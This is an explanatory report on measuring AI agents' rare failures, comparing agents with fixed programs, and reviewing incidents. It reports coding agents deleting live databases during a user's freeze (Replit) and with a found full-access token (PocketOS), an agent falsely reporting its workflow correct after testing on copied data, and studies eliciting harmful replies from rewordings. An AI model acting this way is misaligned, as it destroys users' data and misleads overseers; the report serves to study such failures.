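METR's measurements fit the constant-hazard model only roughly. In early 2025, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where a constant hazard would predict an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. In November 2025, it estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, where a constant hazard would predict an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but a longer 50 percent horizon evidently doesn't guarantee a proportionally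 longer 80 percent horizon. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent may fail some short tasks every time, as the gift-card agent does, and complete some very long ones. A single hazard rate describes the random agent better. Lee's results suggest a further complication, which is that the risk grows once a run has begun to go wrong.

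The difference matters if the retailer tries to predict its agent's performance from published horizons. A clerk needs about two minutes for a refund. Assuming a constant hazard, Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon implies that an agent would fail on about 0.5 percent of two-minute tasks, or 5,000 of a million requests. The same model's 80 percent horizon implies a failure rate of about 1.6 percent, or 16,000 requests. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for refunds, because METR tested different work and few of its tasks resemble a conversation with a customer. The retailer has to measure the failure rate on its own short tasks.

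## Experiments that estimate very rare failures

If the retailer runs a few hundred requests several times each, it can measure the agent's common errors, but it will hardly ever see a bulk refund, which occurs once in 100,000 runs. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, the retailer would need to observe about 100 bulk refunds, which would take about ten million runs. Physicists, chemists and financial analysts have long had the same problem. They make the rare event more common in the experiment, or study how close the system comes to it, and then calculate how rare it is in ordinary use. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models.

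### Rare replies and rare messages

A rare failure can come from the model's random choices, like the random agent's errors, or from particular messages, like the gift-card agent's errors, which came from particular orders. If every message has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a bulk refund, a tester could measure the rate by repeating a single message millions of times. But if one message in 100,000 causes a bulk refund every time, she would see no bulk refunds in that test unless she happened to pick that message. Most real failures probably depend on both the message and chance. The overall rate is the average of each message's chance of failure, over all the messages customers send.

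Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of the requests.

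Another language model decided which replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark 63 percent of requests as failures even if the tested model never failed. An experiment can't reliably measure failure rates below the false-alarm rate of the check it uses to detect failures. This is less of a problem for the retailer's bulk refunds, because ordinary code can count the payments.

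Angell and colleagues also had a model write 25 rewordings of each request that were not meant to trick the models under test. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply about once in eight million attempts. For the most dangerous rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28 percent. A model's rate of harmful replies may therefore differ greatly between two messages with the same meaning.

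### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* tests an altered system that fails more often, then weights each failure to correct for the alteration. The weight is the output's probability in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so a tester with access to both versions can calculate the probability of a whole output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

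Suppose the refund agent can arrive at a bulk refund by misreading the word "everyone" or by confusing two tools with similar names. The testers alter the model to make both mistakes more common and run it 1,000 times:

| Mistake | Original probability | Altered probability | Failures in 1,000 runs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads "everyone" | 8 in a million | 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.00008 | 0.008 |
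| Confuses the tools | 2 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the correct rate, one in 100,000. The testers don't need to know beforehand how likely each mistake is, because they calculate the weights from the text of the failed runs.

The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. Suppose the original agent confuses the tools in 80 runs per million, but the alteration reduces this to one per million. In 999 out of 1,000 such experiments, the testers would see only misreadings and estimate a failure rate of 8 per million, when the true rate is 88. In the remaining experiment, they would see a single confusion with a weight of 80, which would raise their estimate to about 8 percent. The retailer will run only one experiment, so it can't rely on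 the average of all 1,000 being correct.

Yang and colleagues designed iterative unalignment to reduce this danger. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, but penalises the copy for departing from the original's probabilities. If the weights become too uneven during training, the penalty increases.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, with 319 target events as rare as one in a billion. They chose mostly harmless events, such as a particular token appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens, because they could work out the true probabilities and check their estimates. For one group of tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token passages from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 passages to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 percent of attempts, compared with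 92 million for plain sampling. Training the copy required another 38,400 passages for each event, which made the overall reduction in computing time about 950-fold.

The method saved much less when the event was a combination of three words in any order. It needed between 2 and 196 times fewer passages than plain sampling, but for four of the five combinations, training used more compute than the method saved. These events were also more common, so plain sampling needed fewer passages to estimate them. Still, a bulk refund resembles a combination more than a single word, since the agent has to choose the recall tool and give it the right settings.

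The training also needs a measurable hint about what leads to the failure. Yang and colleagues suggest using a step that the failure requires, such as a delete command when the failure is losing important data. The retailer might train its copy to name the recall tool more often. But if the agent could also pay 2,600 customers through separate refunds, training on this hint would steer the copy away from that possibility, and the estimate would be too low.

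Angell and colleagues altered their models more simply, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the models' internal workings to make them less likely to refuse. This reduced the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, finding the right pattern requires examples of the failure, which are hard to collect for the rarest failures. Both methods also require access to the model's internal settings, which a retailer that rents its model won't have.

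### Testing the dangerous messages more often

A retailer without that access can apply importance sampling to the messages instead. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 involves a gift card, and the testers suspect that these requests cause failures. A plain sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one of them. The testers instead draw half of the sample from gift-card requests, and 20 of these 500 runs fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so gift cards contribute 20 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 40 failures per million requests. The testers need to know only how common gift-card requests are. The method reduces the number of runs needed only for gift-card failures, because the other 500 requests are still a small plain sample of everything else.

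Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated the search for inputs that are more likely to cause failures. "Five nines" means 99.999 percent success, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. They first tested random versions, then identified which values occurred in the failures and tested those values more often in the next round.

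The failures were concentrated on particular inputs. On one problem about juggling balls, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made 82 percent of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly failed to multiply 35 by 43. Like the gift-card fault, such errors are easy to correct or block once somebody finds them.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one problem, but most savings were below tenfold and some were close to zero. Savings were largest when the researchers had the model answer 16 times and took the majority answer, which removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. With a majority of four answers, the 156-fold saving almost disappeared. A refund agent acts on a single attempt, so the retailer should expect a smaller benefit. The experiment also fell well short of measuring five nines, since failure rates on the problem the paper uses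 to compare the three models ranged from about one in 1,600 to one in 4,000.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps towards it. It requires a score for how close each run came to failing. If the refund agent always chooses the tool that the model considers most probable, the score could be how far the recall tool was from first place. The test would then go like this:

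1. Run the agent on 1,000 messages and keep the 100 that came closest to a bulk refund.
2. Make small changes to those 100 messages until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes a message further from failure than the cutoff.
3. Keep the closest 100 of the new messages, and repeat.
4. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 messages cause a bulk refund.

If exactly 100 messages cause a bulk refund in the fifth round, the estimated probability is (1/10)^5, or one in 100,000. The whole test takes about 5,000 runs, not counting rejected changes. If the true probability is one in 100,000, a plain test of 5,000 runs would have a 95 percent chance of showing no bulk refunds.

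The changes have to preserve how often customers write each kind of message, or the result will describe a different population. They also have to reach all the ways to fail. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a related method that makes small changes by repeatedly cutting a text at some point and having the model write a new ending. They studied hard-to-read passages from a tiny model trained on children's stories. Yang and colleagues tried this method on the events in their own study. It found none rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38 percent more computing than their method used.

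In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to three very small models with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input makes a chosen token the model's most probable next token, for cases where that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They took the true probabilities from an earlier benchmark that had run each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Small changes are difficult to make in text, so they changed the numbers in the model's last layer instead. As a result, the search may find numbers that no real text would produce.

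Older methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal numbers, avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The typical spread of errors ranged from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000, depending on the method and the test.

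Which method did better depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. Splitting scored better for all three models when tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates counted equally. The rival method scored better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose a score with an adjustable penalty for underestimates, which also works when an estimate is zero. The retailer would probably want a large penalty, since an overestimate might delay the launch but an underestimate could cost it $100,000 per failure.

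In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting on models they could access only by sending prompts and reading replies. They generated each prompt from a short list of random numbers, using the vocabulary of a second, open model. A small change to the numbers gave a slightly different prompt. They tested 10 open models for extremely long or repetitive replies, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for extremely long ones. They report that the method can produce such replies and estimate their probability with as few as 200 prompts.

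These probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and the paper warns against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The choice of behaviour also made splitting easier, because a 5,000-word reply is visibly closer to 10,000 words than a 50-word reply is. An outside observer sees no such intermediate stages in a bulk refund, because the agent pays either one customer or 2,600.

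### Extrapolating from the worst messages

Another approach avoids producing the rarest failures at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, measure each test message's own probability of causing a failure and look at how the highest probability grows as the number of messages increases. At the refund desk, the results might look like this:

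| Number of messages | Chance that the worst one causes a bulk refund | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

The two measured values are 10^−4 and 10^−2. The exponent halves when the number of messages grows tenfold, and the forecast assumes that it will keep halving, to −1 and then −0.5. In general, the method assumes that −log p = C × n^(−b), where p is the failure probability of the worst of n messages, and C and b are constants. Jones and colleagues take this form from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

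In their main experiment, the researchers forecast whether two Claude models from 2024, and the base models behind them, would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They could check these forecasts because they had generated 100,000 prompts for each substance.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent for misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. Only 34 percent of forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. But the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor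 of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were tiny in absolute terms.

Jones and colleagues avoided repeated runs by measuring the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which they could read directly from the model. Otherwise, a tester has to repeat every message many times. Detecting a one-in-10,000 chance in each of 1,000 messages would take at least ten million runs, which is impractical. Testers can reduce the number of runs by dropping the safer messages early or by using importance sampling. In a smaller experiment that used repeated runs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

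Like plain tests, the forecasts assume that the mix of messages stays the same, but Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt to the model.

### From single replies to whole agents

All of these experiments examined single replies, not agents that use tools to carry out a task. Another test by Jones and colleagues came closest to an agent's decisions. In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of only five percentage points, but the researchers caution that a model may behave differently in open-ended situations.

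Importance sampling works less well on longer outputs because the weight is a product with one factor for every token. If the original model gives each token a probability 1 percent higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Iterative unalignment worked well for outputs of 10 to 50 tokens, but an agent's run can be far longer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending their method to conversations but leave the experiment to future work. The extension requires a simulated user, so the result for the refund desk would partly depend on how realistic the simulated customers were.

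For all of these methods, researchers must also define the failure before the experiment starts. An estimate for bulk refunds does not measure the chance that the agent will delete the order history. In a plain test, someone who reads the runs may notice a kind of failure nobody had thought of, but only if it is fairly common.

Whether an error of one or two orders of magnitude matters depends on the decision. With only 128 passages after training, iterative unalignment's estimates for GPT-2's rarest tokens were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. Suppose the retailer could achieve the same accuracy for bulk refunds, where the break-even rate is three per million before any savings on staff. An estimate of one in 100 million would be accurate enough to decide, because even 15 times that rate is far below the limit, but with an estimate of one in a million, the true rate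 could be on either side of it.

A simpler technique may work for the retailer if a failure depends on a single choice. Yang and colleagues calculated their true probabilities by adding up the probability that the model assigned to the target token at each step, whether or not it chose that token. If the agent's model reports its token probabilities, the retailer could do the same for the name of the recall tool in ordinary test runs. Even if ten thousand runs included no bulk refunds, the token probabilities might show that the agent had, on average, a one-in-100,000 chance of choosing the tool. This estimate would be too low if the agent usually chooses the recall tool only after an unusual chain of reasoning, because ordinary runs would rarely contain that reasoning.

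## Comparisons of agents with programs on the same task

The retailer can't judge an agent's failure rate until it knows how often the rules engine fails on the same requests. Few researchers have given one task to both kinds of system and counted the errors. Their comparisons are small, and most favour the program, partly because of the tasks the researchers chose.

### Fetching medical reports

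A breast specialist in Brazil used to download her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website by hand. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) automated the job with a script that clicks through the site in a fixed order and, separately, with an agent that chooses its own clicks. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. Both systems used the same code to filter exams by date and keyword. Each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, and made 456 decisions about whether to download a document.

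| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Only the agent missed any reports. A missing report could delay a diagnosis, whereas an unnecessary download wastes a little time and may breach a patient's privacy.

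It missed all five in the first round. The published differences between the rounds imply that the agent made 12 errors in the first and four in the second, while the script made two in one round and three in the other. Schulz and colleagues traced the script's errors to code that sometimes read the wrong part of the page. After they corrected it, the errors did not recur in later tests. They could not explain why the agent's results varied so much. For anyone choosing between the two systems, being able to find and fix the cause of errors may matter more than the gap of 2.4 percentage points.

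According to the study, both systems downloaded every expected report for the 65 patients registered with the laboratory, but this can't be true of the agent's first round because it contradicts the study's other results.

The comparison favoured the script because the website kept the same layout throughout. People choose agents largely for their ability to adapt to changes, which this study did not test. A stronger model might also have done better. Both systems could only download documents, which limited the damage they could do, so the study provides no evidence about severe failures.

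### Three office tasks

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, also measured how long each system took to set up. RPA, or robotic process automation, is the industry's name for scripts that operate other software. They built scripts with UiPath, a commercial tool, and compared them with an Anthropic agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and controls a computer through its screen.

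| Task | Successful runs, script | Successful runs, agent | Time per run, script / agent | Set-up time, script / agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet data into a form with a changing layout | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s / none | 40 min / none |
| Report when a share price falls below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s / 110 s | 38 min / 10 min |
| Copy the details of four invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s / 203 s | 240 min / 15 min |

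The agent's software kept freezing on the first task, so the researchers recorded only one run. Before it froze, the agent had found the right fields even when the layout changed. On the invoices, it sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, and those runs usually failed.

With ten runs per task, even the difference between ten successes and six could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The script's perfect record is also weak evidence of reliability, because it is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about one in four.

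The agent was much faster to set up, but only one developer took part and built each automation once. About two hours of the developer's work on the invoice script went to learning a tool and correcting a mistake. Each invoice run by the agent cost about $0.28. If the developer's time costs $60 an hour, the 225 minutes saved would pay for about 800 runs. Průcha and colleagues therefore suggest using agents for small, infrequent jobs. The retailer's refund desk handles a million requests a year and already has a program, so it would gain little from faster setup.

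### Tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) asked four language models to complete tax returns for 51 invented American cases, given all the necessary information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32 percent of the returns entirely right. It got 81 percent of the individual lines right, but an error in one line often caused errors in the lines that depended on it.

Some errors were small. For a taxpayer with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the percentage rates for each tax bracket and calculated a tax of $2,789. The official instructions require a printed table for incomes below $100,000, and that table gives $2,792. Accepting errors of up to $5 on each line raised Gemini's score to 52 percent.

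These scores are out of date because the models are from 2025 and newer ones are far better at long calculations. The test also could not show that a model was more accurate than the program it was compared with. Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, which makes that program, a tax engine that calculates returns. They took the test cases from the company's own tests and treated the engine's verified results as correct, so the engine scored 100 percent by definition. If the engine applied a tax rule incorrectly, a model that applied it correctly would lose marks.

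The models also had to work without tools. A tax agent in actual use could look up the table or pass the figures to a tax engine. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can do the engine's calculations itself, which few organisations would need.

### Invoices in hundreds of layouts

The model has the advantage when nobody can describe the inputs in advance. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many of them badly scanned. A program with fixed text patterns correctly extracted 20.3 percent of the key fields, such as the date and the total, while Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 80.0 percent. The patterns did worst on amounts of money, at 9.2 percent, because an invoice contains many amounts and only the context shows which one is the total.

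A set of fixed patterns is a weak baseline, since a company that had processed invoices for years would probably have a better program. The model also got one field in five wrong. Still, the result fairly illustrates the case of the refund desk's kettle message, which the rules engine can't read at all and an agent can read but may misunderstand.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides much larger comparisons, and in some of them a learned system performs better on average but has a worse tail. The learned systems are neural networks trained on decades of weather data to predict temperature, wind and other variables. They are not language-model agents, but they are replacing programs that calculate the weather from physical equations, and researchers can soon check both kinds of forecast against the actual weather.

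*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Europe's leading physics-based model forecast records better than AI models did, even though AI models lead on many general benchmarks. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors more closely, using forecasts for 2022. It defined a record as weather more extreme than any seen in the same place and month between 1979 and 2017.

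| | Physics-based model | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Heat records missed | 47% | 70–82% |
| Cold records missed | 49% | 65–94% |
| Wind records missed | 62% | 90–96% |
| Forecast heat records that did not occur | 65% | 29–50% |

Over all days, the best AI model predicted temperature more accurately than the physics-based model at every range beyond one day. It does poorly on records largely because it was trained to minimize average squared error. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that tomorrow's high will be 34°C and a 10 percent chance that it will be 44°C, and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 35°C, so a model trained this way will forecast an ordinary hot day even if it has correctly estimated the chance of a record.

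The table also shows that the physics-based model raised more false alarms, so the ranking depends on how the researchers score errors. The physics-based model scores better if they count only days when a record occurred, but a forecaster who predicted a record every day would also do well on that test. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The AI models generally score better under another measure, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. The retailer could make the same mistake by testing its agent only on fraudulent requests, since an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

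Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with a set of physics-based forecasts for 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI models. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 percent, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

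This study covers only heat and a single year, but it weakens the idea that learned systems are inherently worse at extremes. The older models did worse on extremes because of what their developers trained them to produce. Researchers found this weakness only by examining the records separately, because the models' average scores were good.

### Having a model write the program

Instead of keeping its engine or installing an agent, the retailer can have a model write a better rules engine, test it, and run it without the model. The new engine might correct the toaster rule and cover a hundred exceptions that nobody had time to program. Assessors could inspect it as thoroughly as the old one, which they can't do with an agent.

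Trooskens and colleagues call this approach "compiled AI". Their system works as follows:

1. A person describes the task in a structured file.
2. Ordinary software selects tested templates for routine parts, such as reading a database or retrying a failed connection.
3. A model writes a short function, usually 20 to 50 lines, that contains the business rules.
4. Software scans the code for security weaknesses, checks its syntax and data types, runs it on test cases in isolation, and compares its results with known correct answers.
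5. If the code fails a check, the model receives the error and writes a new version.
6. The finished program goes into use and makes its decisions without the model.

Some tasks still require a model to read text. In one of the paper's examples, a health insurer decides whether to pay for a diabetes drug. A model reads the doctor's notes and fills in four fields, including whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Code then applies the insurer's rules and sends the case to a person if a blood-sugar value is implausible. The program limits the model to one narrow job, as in the partial replacement of the refund desk. On the invoices, this arrangement matched the 80.0 percent that the model alone scored on key fields, and it scored 80.4 percent on the lists of purchased items, compared with the model's 74.5 percent.

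On 400 simpler tasks, which required choosing the right software function and giving it the right values, 384 of the generated programs passed all the checks. The other 16 ran without errors but gave wrong results. Only the comparison with known answers caught them, and somebody has to supply those answers. Trooskens and colleagues describe the 384 accepted programs as 100 percent reliable, but the programs were accepted because they passed the checks, so the figure does not show how reliable they would be on new inputs. The security scan missed five of 20 deliberately vulnerable pieces of code.

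The savings are easier to establish. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens once, while calling the model directly took 552 tokens per task, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 tasks. The researchers estimate that a million tasks a month would cost $555 with the program and $22,000 with the model. Several of them work for XY.AI Labs, whose system they were testing.

### Turning an agent's runs into a program

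When a task is hard to describe fully in advance, developers can let an agent do it for a while, record its successful runs, and turn the recurring steps into a program.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that resolves faults in a cloud network with tens of thousands of incidents a month. An agent handles each new kind of fault. Once the agent has completed at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, and taken the same actions in at least 90 percent of them, the system turns the procedure into a fixed series of steps that calls a model only to interpret information. After another 50 successful runs and a human review, the system can remove the model entirely. Over eight months, programs without a model grew from none to about 45 percent of all runs, and the agent's share fell to about 25 percent. The cost per incident fell by more than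 70 percent while the number of incidents roughly doubled.

Malik, who works for Microsoft, acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison. He argues that each step towards a fixed program preserves or improves safety, because a program's behaviour is easier to reproduce and check. But a program with a wrong rule will repeat its mistake every time. The thresholds are also low for high-stakes actions. Even 50 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 17, so safety depends heavily on the human review.

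In one case, a manufacturer's update changed the format of a device's output, and a fixed program could no longer read it. Because the program failed visibly, the system detected the failure and restored the version that used a model, which could read the new format. Schulz and colleagues had no opportunity to test this kind of adaptability.

Programs can also go wrong without any visible error. In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026), who work for the company RightNow AI, built a system that turns an agent's recorded decisions into programs, uses them for inputs that resemble earlier ones, and sends other inputs back to the agent. They tested it on 300 support tickets and changed the mix of tickets three times. The programs answered 253 of them, and the total cost was less than a sixth of what it would have been with the agent answering all 300. But when the test for resemblance was too loose,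 48.9 percent of the programs' answers were wrong, with no sign of a problem. The refund desk would face the same danger if customers began to use familiar words for a new kind of claim.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. It used three everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. One was to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and turn off the other alarms. For each task, a second agent read the records of 14 to 17 successful runs and wrote a workflow. Code performed most of the steps. Where a step needed judgment, such as matching a request to a music genre, a small model chose from a fixed list. One of the three workflows needed no model.

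The workflows completed all 30 test cases, and the original agent completed 29. A typical workflow run cost about one hundredth as much as an agent run and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The savings covered the cost of creating a workflow after 31 to 50 runs. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't claim that the workflows are more reliable, since a system that fails one time in ten could also complete 30 cases in a row. The test cases repeated requests from the recorded runs with only the data changed, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar wording.

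The workflows were much more reliable when made from three recorded runs than from one. When made from one, the alarm workflow completed four of ten test cases and the song workflow completed two, because the second agent had mistaken details of that run for fixed parts of the task. When made from three, both completed all ten. Similarly, a refund program made from the lamp request alone would have no 60-day limit for damaged goods. A program made from thousands of recorded runs would have that limit, but it would have no rule for a rare type of fraud if none of those runs included it.

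### Who checks the generated program

In an earlier trial by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the second agent copied the list of musicians from the recorded runs, tested its workflow on this copy, and reported that the workflow was correct. It had never checked the workflow against the real app. The researchers then added a rule that every value must come from the system itself.

A model that writes both a program and its tests can also get the program right but write tests that miss faults. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write three small services and their tests from written requirements, five times each. All 15 programs passed a hidden set of tests. The model's own tests detected an average of 85.1 percent of 46 faults planted in correct versions of the services.

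A second copy of the same model, without access to the first copy's reasoning or tests, wrote tests that detected 95.4 percent of the faults. One fault that the first copy's tests never detected concerned repeated payments. The first copy's program recognised a repeated payment request even if the user had started a new session, but none of its tests checked this. If a later change broke that feature, all its tests would still pass. At the refund desk, a customer could then receive the same refund twice.

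GPT-5.5, a model from another company, detected no more faults than the first copy's own tests. The study compared only one pair of models, which is too few to establish whether different models generally make better checkers. Two copies of the same model may still misread a requirement in the same way, which would be a common-cause failure.

Independent tests also raised false alarms. If the retailer had refused to release any program that failed one of the second copy's tests, it would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. Most of these alarms came from a defect in the researchers' testing software, and when they corrected it, the number fell to eight. Since every program was correct, the experiment couldn't show how many faulty ones would get through.

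A mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence than tests, but it takes a lot of expert work. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 22 person-years. The paper presents an agent that writes such proofs and submits each step to Rocq, an established proof checker. Rocq rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the agent. The agent proved 30.9 percent of the statements in a set drawn from program verification.

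If such agents improve, proofs could become practical for a program as small as the refund engine, but someone at the retailer would still have to decide what to prove. A proof that the engine follows its five rules would cover every possible request, but the engine would still wrongly refuse to refund the customer's toaster, because it is following those rules when it refuses.

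## Incidents and field reports

Researchers seldom give an agent the means to do serious damage. In the Brazilian comparison, for example, the agent could only download documents. Companies are sometimes less careful, and most of the evidence about severe failures in real use comes from reports of their incidents. Early reports are often wrong about the damage, and in one recent case they may have been wrong about whether an agent was involved.

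### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which had access to the application's live database. Lemkin declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything, but it then ran commands that deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses the case as an example of an agent breaking a rule its user had set. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent could still change the database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) adds that the agent issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one.

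The accounts of the freeze and the recovery come from Lemkin. According to the agent, a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless cite the case as one of real data loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

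A script with the same access could also have deleted the database, and developers sometimes run scripts against the wrong system. But a script runs only when somebody starts or schedules it, so a team can enforce a freeze by not running its scripts. Lemkin's agent was still running during the freeze and choosing its own commands.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these events:

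1. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing.
2. It came across login details that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. For this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account.
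4. The agent sent Railway a single delete request. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and within nine seconds the live database was gone.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

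Railway published its own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the token and the request, but the two accounts differ on other points:

| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been less powerful? | No, every Railway token had full powers | Yes, narrower tokens existed, but Railway had not made the choice obvious |
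| What happened to the backups? | They were stored in the deleted volume and disappeared with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |
| How much data did PocketOS lose? | Three months of records | None |

Tom's Hardware reported that the data were soon recovered, apparently in full, and quoted Crane's announcement that Railway's chief executive had told him so. The damage was therefore an outage and a weekend of emergency work. But some accounts still describe a permanent loss. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports the recovery but also repeats Crane's earlier statement that three months of reservations are gone, and it wrongly says that Anthropic operates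 Cursor.

Much of the press coverage concerned the agent's "confession", a list of rules it said it had broken, which it produced when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it afterwards and a plausible explanation can be false. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which fits the other facts. It also quoted a rule never to guess, which it broke by its own account, and a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The second rule did not clearly cover deleting a storage volume.

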